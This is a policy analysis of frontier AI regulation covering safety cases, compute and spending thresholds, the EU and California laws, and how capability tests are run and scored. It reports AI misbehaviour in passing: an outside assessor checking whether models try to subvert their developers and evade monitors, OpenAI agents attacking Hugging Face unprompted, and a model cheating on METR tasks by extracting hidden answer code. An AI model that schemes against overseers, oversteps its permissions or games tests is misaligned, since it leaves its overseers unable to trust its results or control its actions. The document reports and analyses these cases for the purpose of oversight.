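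In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

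The usual remedy is to have someone else review the case. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, and it says their work will complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
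- strong tests don't bring out such behavior
- the models haven't attempted it during use inside the company
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

These claims are useful to test because a single good counterexample could refute any of them. A claim that the safeguards are "robust" would be much harder to refute. It also helps that Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

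Apollo's independence has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Thezvi thinks highly of the four assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

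Even a thorough review doesn't settle who has to be persuaded. When a drug company applies to sell a drug, the agency decides whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI makes that decision about its own models, subject to possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. If Apollo finds a serious flaw in one of the four claims, OpenAI's leaders will still decide whether the model moves to the next stage.

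## The case against fixed numerical triggers

A law that requires developers to show that their models are safe has to define which developers it covers, and legislators usually do that with a number. Under California's law, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 0.99 × 10^26 isn't, though nobody could tell the two apart by using them. Most critics of fixed numbers accept that any cutoff produces odd cases like this. They object mainly because frontier AI changes too fast, and its models differ too much, for anyone to choose a good number in advance. They would rather have people judge each company or model on all the evidence.

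### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Legislators set a rule's content before people act, while a court sets a standard's content afterwards by deciding what was reasonable.

A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to study the question first, but drivers and judges can then apply it at less cost. If a rule costs *R* more to write and saves *s* each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall after *R*/*s* cases.

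Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting a good speed limit takes 3,000 days of expert work and saves two days on each dispute. It saves as much work as it took after 1,500 disputes, which a large state would soon reach. A good AI threshold might also take 3,000 days but save 50 days on each model, so it would need to be used on 60 models, which takes three years if 20 models a year come close enough to the line to need a decision. But at the growth rate that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months. By then the experts would have used the threshold on only 33 models, and they would have to set a new one.

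Speeding cases are also similar to one another, whereas one AI model may write software inside a bank and another may design proteins. A single threshold for both will probably be too strict for one and too lax for the other.

But Kaplow's analysis doesn't favor the critics on every point. He separates how complex a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act, so a regulator could address different risks by writing a more detailed rule, with separate thresholds for biology and cyberattacks. Waiting to set the content is better only when nobody can list the relevant details beforehand. He also finds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. If a release causes permanent harm, it is too late for the company to learn afterwards that it acted unreasonably. Critics who take catastrophe seriously therefore tend to want continuing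 supervision or a judgment before release, rather than a lawsuit afterwards.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making a company's size, rather than a model's properties, the main trigger for regulation. Some of the risks it describes don't come from a model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such mistakes.

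Other risks come from combinations of models. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Someone who could use both might be far more dangerous than someone who could use only one, but a regulator who tested each model separately could pass them both.

A company-based law also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. The law could also require it to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or raise the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

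One argument against fixed triggers is that AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Since an AI company keeps changing its models and safeguards after release, a single approval may soon stop being good evidence of safety.

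Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is still numerical, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. It would cover a well-funded start-up with small sales, which California's revenue test puts in the lower tier. They expect the figure to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries, regulators could treat businesses under common control as one, as they already do in banking.

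Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is weakest on small companies. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a company could do ten in a year for only $700 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They think large companies would still need special supervision then, and society would have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure.

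Banking is also a mixed precedent, because access to a company helps only if officials are willing to act on what they see. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded the next month that the supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

### Safety depends on the surroundings

In *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people mostly can't say whether a model is safe without describing where and how someone will use it. They also call the 10^26 compute threshold rather arbitrary.

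Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say only that a project is due tomorrow and link to a web page with the details. Only the page is malicious, and it isn't shown to the model. A developer couldn't stop its model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defenses, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

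The same reasoning applies to biology. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about growing cells, and would still need a laboratory and materials. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that testers should stop testing whether people can misuse a model, since they always can, and should instead look for early signs of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare.

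If this is right, no test score or quantity of compute can settle whether a release is safe. But the argument has limits, some of which the two writers acknowledge. They write mainly about misuse, and they accept that a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that developers can sometimes reduce risk best by changing the model and sometimes by changing the system around it, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a malicious user. The attack depended both on their surroundings, since better confinement could have stopped them, and on their ability to carry it out.

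The obvious alternative, regulating uses, can be more burdensome than regulating models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As they read it, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Most employers know much less about such an algorithm than the company that built it, and they would have even less chance of discovering that a model had learned during training to deceive people.

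### Show the harm first

A third group of critics objects to the burden of proof that a threshold places on developers. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that experiments with new technologies should generally be "permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. On this view, a large number of computing operations is not evidence of harm, so it can't justify requiring a developer to prove that a model is safe.

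The argument rests on experience with technologies whose dangers people could correct as they appeared. Officials usually can't foresee what an invention will be good for, and a business that has to ask permission may never start. If a new app has a serious flaw, the company can fix it and compensate its customers.

That is a good reason to leave most software alone. It is less persuasive when the first clear evidence of harm might be an epidemic, or when the developer has most of the evidence, as with frontier models. Anyone who wants restrictions to wait for evidence therefore has some reason to support laws that make companies disclose it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are uncertain how large the risks are, and they think reducing that uncertainty is perhaps the main task of regulation for now.

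### Newsom's veto and his signature

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has been on both sides of this debate. In 2024 the legislature sent him SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages for harm caused by a breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to give the attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models they controlled. The bill used a rule for who was covered and a standard, reasonable care, for what they had to do.

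Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict requirements on even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

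The first complaint suggests that the bill covered too few models, and the second that it covered too many uses. Both are consistent with wanting to judge actual risk instead of size, which is how he framed the choice. He wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he didn't share Thierer's default, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

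Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't prescribe particular standards for doing so. Large developers choose their own capability thresholds and must comply with the frameworks they publish. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the act doesn't make developers liable for harm people later do with their models.

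The same governor rejected a numerical threshold when it triggered liability for harm but accepted it when it mainly triggered publication and reporting requirements. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only mild requirements.

It is weak evidence, though, because other things changed as well. Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts in the meantime, and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) describes it as a roadmap. The message also mentions the lack of a national law, but it doesn't discuss the compute threshold, so it gives no sign that he had changed his mind about the threshold.

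Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubts that Newsom would have been more willing to sign a bill that covered smaller models. The history of SB 53 gives this suspicion some support. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 left out smaller models, yet he signed SB 53 after legislators made this problem worse by removing foundation models below the compute threshold during negotiations. In the act's findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

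### Just below the line

Companies can also avoid a duty tied to a fixed number by keeping their models just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could do this by exploiting the different ways of counting compute. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch them, which would take up both sides' time without making anyone safer.

Nvidia did something similar with its chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded a set computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The next month, Nvidia said it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. This was legal, and Nvidia openly said the chip passed the government's test. In October 2023, the department dropped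 the data-transfer condition and brought the A800 under the controls, but by then Nvidia had been selling the chip for about a year.

When a duty applies only to products that meet two conditions, a company can avoid it by missing whichever condition is easier to miss. California's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue. Few companies would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million, but some might cut their training compute slightly to stay under the compute threshold.

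How much compute a developer would have to cut to avoid a threshold depends on how far above it the planned run is. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could get under California's threshold by cutting about 5%, which would hardly affect the model. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut 80%. It would be foolish to do that just to avoid publishing a report, so a threshold well below the frontier still covers the leading developers. Nvidia had a stronger motive, because it would otherwise have lost sales of its best chips in a large market.

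Adjusting to stay below a threshold can be useful. If drivers slow from 70 to 54 miles per hour to avoid a ticket, the speed limit has worked. It is harmful when companies can lower the measured number without reducing the danger much. With capability thresholds, the worst form is to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that if finding such an ability brought a company under regulation, companies would investigate less and disclose less.

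### The trouble with judgment

Without a number, officials would have to argue with a company about its model, often using the company's own test results. The company would know how hard its staff had tried to make the model misbehave and how much a delay would cost. Officials couldn't easily check a claim that another month of testing would be ruinous. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the government's shortage of technical experts as a reason to supervise only a few large companies, but that shortage is also a reason to doubt that officials would win many of these arguments.

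A company can't make some of these arguments when the trigger is a number. The regulator still has to check the figure, but it can ask questions without first showing that the particular model is worrying. This helps explain why California's law requires officials, when they make their annual recommendations for changes to its definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

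Companies also need a stated threshold if they are to hold back together. Suppose two companies each promise to stop before their models become "too dangerous" if the other does too. When one releases a powerful model, it can say the model wasn't too dangerous, and the other has no clear way to prove otherwise. If they had agreed to stop when a model could break into a well-defended network without help, an outside tester might be able to determine whether the company had broken its promise. Newman and colleagues favor thresholds set by independent bodies partly because the whole industry could share them. A $1 billion spending test can identify which companies to supervise but not when they should stop.

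Much of the case against fixed numerical triggers is an objection to using a number as the final test. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that a law could use a threshold of 10^26 operations to select companies and then cover all of those companies' risky activities. The EU AI Act already allows exceptions both above and below its compute threshold.

California left less room to correct mistakes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless the legislature passes another law.

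## Does training compute still track danger?

California's compute threshold (10^26 operations) and the EU's (10^25) have stayed the same. But since Heim and Koessler argued for such thresholds in 2024, developers have found ways to improve models without using much more compute. The thresholds now miss some very capable models, and the EU's also covers many that have fallen far behind the frontier.

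### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, reached this conclusion in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

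Developers first pre-train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then post-train it by having it practice tasks and learn from feedback. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they worked out how to post-train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs only $20 million to pre-train, with the same post-training cost. The exact saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark.

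OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but large models are slower to experiment on, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it didn't have time to wait.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below California's threshold. If that is right, GPT-5 was below it too, and OpenAI's best model in August 2025 wouldn't count as a frontier model in California. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were twice as high, though, that model would be over the threshold. In Epoch AI's example, the total cost falls about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. A ninefold cut in GPT-4.5's compute would give about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold as well, but Epoch AI doesn't claim that GPT-5 saved that much.

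Reasoning models also do more computing each time someone uses them. A model may fail a problem when it answers at once and solve it when it can work for an hour, with no change in its training compute. A study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), lists this as one reason the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Another is that developers increasingly train models on text written by other models.

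These comparisons count only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. The $1 billion spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would have covered OpenAI in both years.

The break may also be temporary. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. At that point, tripling it would double total training compute. Developers can then no longer make large gains with little extra compute, and have to go back to larger training runs to make further progress. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.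 If it was right, training compute should again help to identify the leading models, but it still wouldn't help to identify models that reproduce older abilities with less compute.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and better data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations to train takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

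Estimates of *r* vary a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly factor of about 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had risen to about 4. A factor of 6 is slightly above the 2024 range, but newer post-training methods make it worth considering.

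For an ability that takes 10^25 operations today, these rates give:

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed in two years | Rough cost in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 | $1.1 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | $400,000 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | $230,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | $100,000 |

(The costs start from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations and assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate they cite.)

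Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls well below the EU's threshold within two years. At the faster rates, a university department could afford to train one.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, which Epoch AI thinks o1 probably exceeded.

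These rates come mostly from general measures, such as how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to train a model that can help someone grow a virus might fall more slowly, or faster if a developer trained the model for that purpose. But a fixed compute threshold would keep covering models with a given ability only if the compute needed for that ability barely fell.

### Distillation and open models

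A developer can save even more compute through distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher answers a large set of questions, often writing out its reasoning, and the student learns to produce the same text. The student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error, because the teacher has already done so.

DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. After extensive trial-and-error training, the model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, it solved 73%. Judging by Epoch AI's figure for a larger model in the same family, training this second version took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in total, nearly all of them in Alibaba's original pre-training.

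The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total. If it did, a regulator would have to decide how to divide that compute when a developer uses the same examples to train several students, as DeepSeek did. Developers also wouldn't always be able to count it, because they may distill a rival's model through ordinary paid access without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

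Models small enough for a personal computer will usually stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. To reach it, a model with 32 billion parameters would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Alibaba used. Yet these models aren't far behind the frontier. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded from open models that people can run on a personal computer that any new frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

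The real lag may be longer than benchmarks suggest, because developers can train a small model for the tests. If the lag is similar for dangerous abilities, a company could put strong safeguards on a model that can help with a weapon, and within a year people could get the same help from a smaller model with no safeguards. The smaller model would probably fall below both California's and the EU's compute thresholds.

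### What the EU's line catches

The opposite error is easier to count. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but can't rule out. The newest entries are from about mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. Other counts may differ because Epoch AI counts training runs, not fine-tuned variants of the same model.

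Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision, with 14 rated low-precision and ten speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Alibaba model was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, so an estimate based on its scores would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

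That exercise also gives some support to using compute. If compute can be estimated from scores to within a factor of two or so, scores and compute are still closely related, at least among ordinary models of similar efficiency. Compute is therefore much better at separating models whose compute differs a hundredfold than models whose compute differs threefold. Epoch AI didn't use the method on reasoning models, because the relationship may be different for them.

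The list includes GPT-4, which was the most advanced model in March 2023 but is now far behind, even though the EU's threshold is supposed to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It also includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI looked for biology models above the threshold and found none, which supports Newsom's complaint that a law aimed at large models can overlook small, specialized ones.

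Far fewer models have exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 so far. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above it, and the figure for Claude is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. By 2030, its central projection is 235, with a range of 61 to 528.

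### The EU debate over raising the line

The AI Act's drafters expected this. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, says the threshold should change with algorithms and hardware and that benchmarks should supplement it (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch AI's list already includes models from 12 companies, though some may not sell in Europe.

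Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and it planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025.

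Epoch AI estimates that the two models on its list from Mistral, the leading French developer, took 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Raising the EU's threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 would exempt both. Raising it to California's 10^26 would also exempt GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A regulator could defend raising the threshold if tests had shown that models of this size were harmless. The cost to local companies is a separate reason for raising it, and would be just as strong if the models were dangerous.

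In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments were urging an update, according to Bertuzzi. A broader amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, postponing several other deadlines but leaving the duties for the largest models in place, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

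That version of the law keeps the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission's website still showed it in late October. The Commission had therefore probably not changed it by December 2026. Even if the Commission adopted an amendment in November, Parliament and the member states would normally have three months to object before the change took effect.

There is also no good evidence that the European Commission has used its other tool, designating a model because of its capabilities or impact. The Commission's *Article 52* page says that the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't link to one. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the power to designate models below the compute threshold, but it names no model designated that way.

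### Moving the line

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which better algorithms make increasingly difficult. They also recommend regular reviews to keep the number up to date. A regulator could do something similar by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. In Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 notable models meet that description in 2030. A regulator could supervise those much more closely than the 235 models that would have passed 10^26 by then.

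One drawback is that developers might not know whether they were covered, since that would depend on their rivals' secret training runs. A regulator could fix this by publishing a new compute threshold every year.

A more serious drawback of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and today's largest run uses 10^27 operations and produces the first model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The model is above the threshold of 10^26, so the regulator tests it. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, the threshold rises to about 2.1 × 10^27 in two years. If training efficiency also triples each year, a model with the same ability would then take only 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, about a nineteenth of the threshold, so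 the threshold wouldn't catch it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests a better rule for scheduled updates: raise the threshold only if tests of the latest generation find nothing dangerous. In the example, the regulator would keep the threshold at 10^26 after finding the weapons ability. That would work for about two years. After that, the regulator would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year to keep catching models with the ability, and it would soon be supervising hundreds of developers. A footnote in the article acknowledges the conflict between raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier and lowering it to keep covering dangerous models, but doesn't resolve it.

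Adding a second test to a compute threshold can correct one kind of error, and which kind depends on whether a law requires both tests or either one. California's heavier duties require high compute *and* high revenue, which spares small companies but leaves out dangerous models that don't meet both tests. The EU covers models with high compute *or* with capabilities that justify a designation, which can catch more dangerous models but requires someone to look for them. Some versions of SB 1047 took the second approach, including models whose capabilities were similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but sometimes necessary. I think it is essential for any law meant to cover dangerous models after they become cheap to train.

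Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, so a law that covers cheap models needs an inexpensive way to choose which ones to test. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many existing benchmarks into a few scores for general capability. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 operations in May 2025. Running ordinary benchmarks on a few hundred models is feasible, and a regulator could then order full tests for those that scored unusually well for their size. The scores would still have to be compared with a fixed level as well as with the latest frontier models, because a comparison with the frontier alone would again miss dangerous models that are behind it.

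Training compute does not reliably show whether a model is dangerous, since R1 and o1 had similar abilities but were probably on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler never proposed using it that way. It still works reasonably well as a filter for finding the developers likely to produce a new ability first, provided that someone keeps the threshold current and sets it low enough to allow for cases like GPT-5. It works badly for finding everyone who can reproduce that ability a year or two later, and no threshold will fix that for long.

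## Can a capability be measured well enough to trip a line?

Training-compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models, so regulators and companies also need to test what a model can do. But a model's results can vary widely depending on how people run and score the tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

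### One model, three time horizons

METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR can estimate the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

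Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. (This threshold is invented.) Here is how the three estimates compare with it:

| Treatment of cheating | Central estimate | 95% interval | Central estimate over 24 hours? | Upper end over? | Lower end over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | No | Yes | No |
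| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | – | – |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work anyway. Counting it as success probably overstates the model's ability, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have done a day's programming, though it does show some skill at breaking into things, which might matter for a cyber threshold. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

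### Which end of the interval has to cross?

Under METR's usual method, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours. The 24-hour threshold falls inside that interval, so even people who accept the method can't tell from the result whether the model needs the safeguards.

If only the upper end of the range has to cross the threshold, the model needs the safeguards. The developer bears the uncertainty, because it has to act unless it can show that the time horizon is below 24 hours. If the lower end has to cross too, the model doesn't need the safeguards, and the public bears the uncertainty, because the developer may release a model without them that is over the threshold. Using the central estimate divides the risk of error more evenly, as the civil standard of proof does.

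If we convert the intervals to probabilities as for the biology trial, METR's usual method gives about a 10% chance that the time horizon is over 24 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts raises the chance to about 90%. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would require safeguards in both cases, and a rule based on the lower end would require them in neither.

The earlier formula, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), gives the ratio of harm to cost at which each rule is right. The upper-end rule requires safeguards once there is a 2.5% chance that the model is over the threshold, which is the right cutoff if the harm is 39 times the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The lower-end rule doesn't require them until the chance reaches 97.5%, which is right only if unnecessary safeguards cost 39 times as much as the harm. That assumption is hard to defend for a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes.

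The lower-end rule also rewards a company for testing less, because a smaller test widens the interval and pulls its lower end down.

A threshold stated only as a number of hours does not assign the burden of proof. In practice, the company running the test will usually assign it, perhaps only after seeing the result.

### The software around the model

Most tests run a model inside a harness, software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

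In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. This difference affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard one.

People can easily mistake a change of harness for progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, a gap of 92 points. When both models used the same harness, the gap was 55 points, which is still a large improvement.

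OpenAI had already shown that the harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how two engineers raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on similar memory features. They investigated because the low score puzzled them. A company that wants to release its model would welcome a low score on a weapons test, so it has less reason to look for a setting that is lowering the score.

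The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. For a safety threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, because customers and criminals will use whatever software works best. Jackson and colleagues similarly want risk models to cover the whole system, including its tools and interfaces.

### Attempts, budgets and versions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

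Suppose that a threshold applies to any model that "can take over the network". A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five attempts in a row (0.7^5), so a tester who stopped after five might conclude that it can't. A criminal with ten tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may not get ten tries, though. AISI's network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A usable threshold would have to specify a success rate, a number of attempts and how well defended the network is.

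AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was probably better, because it also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had failed to complete that network.

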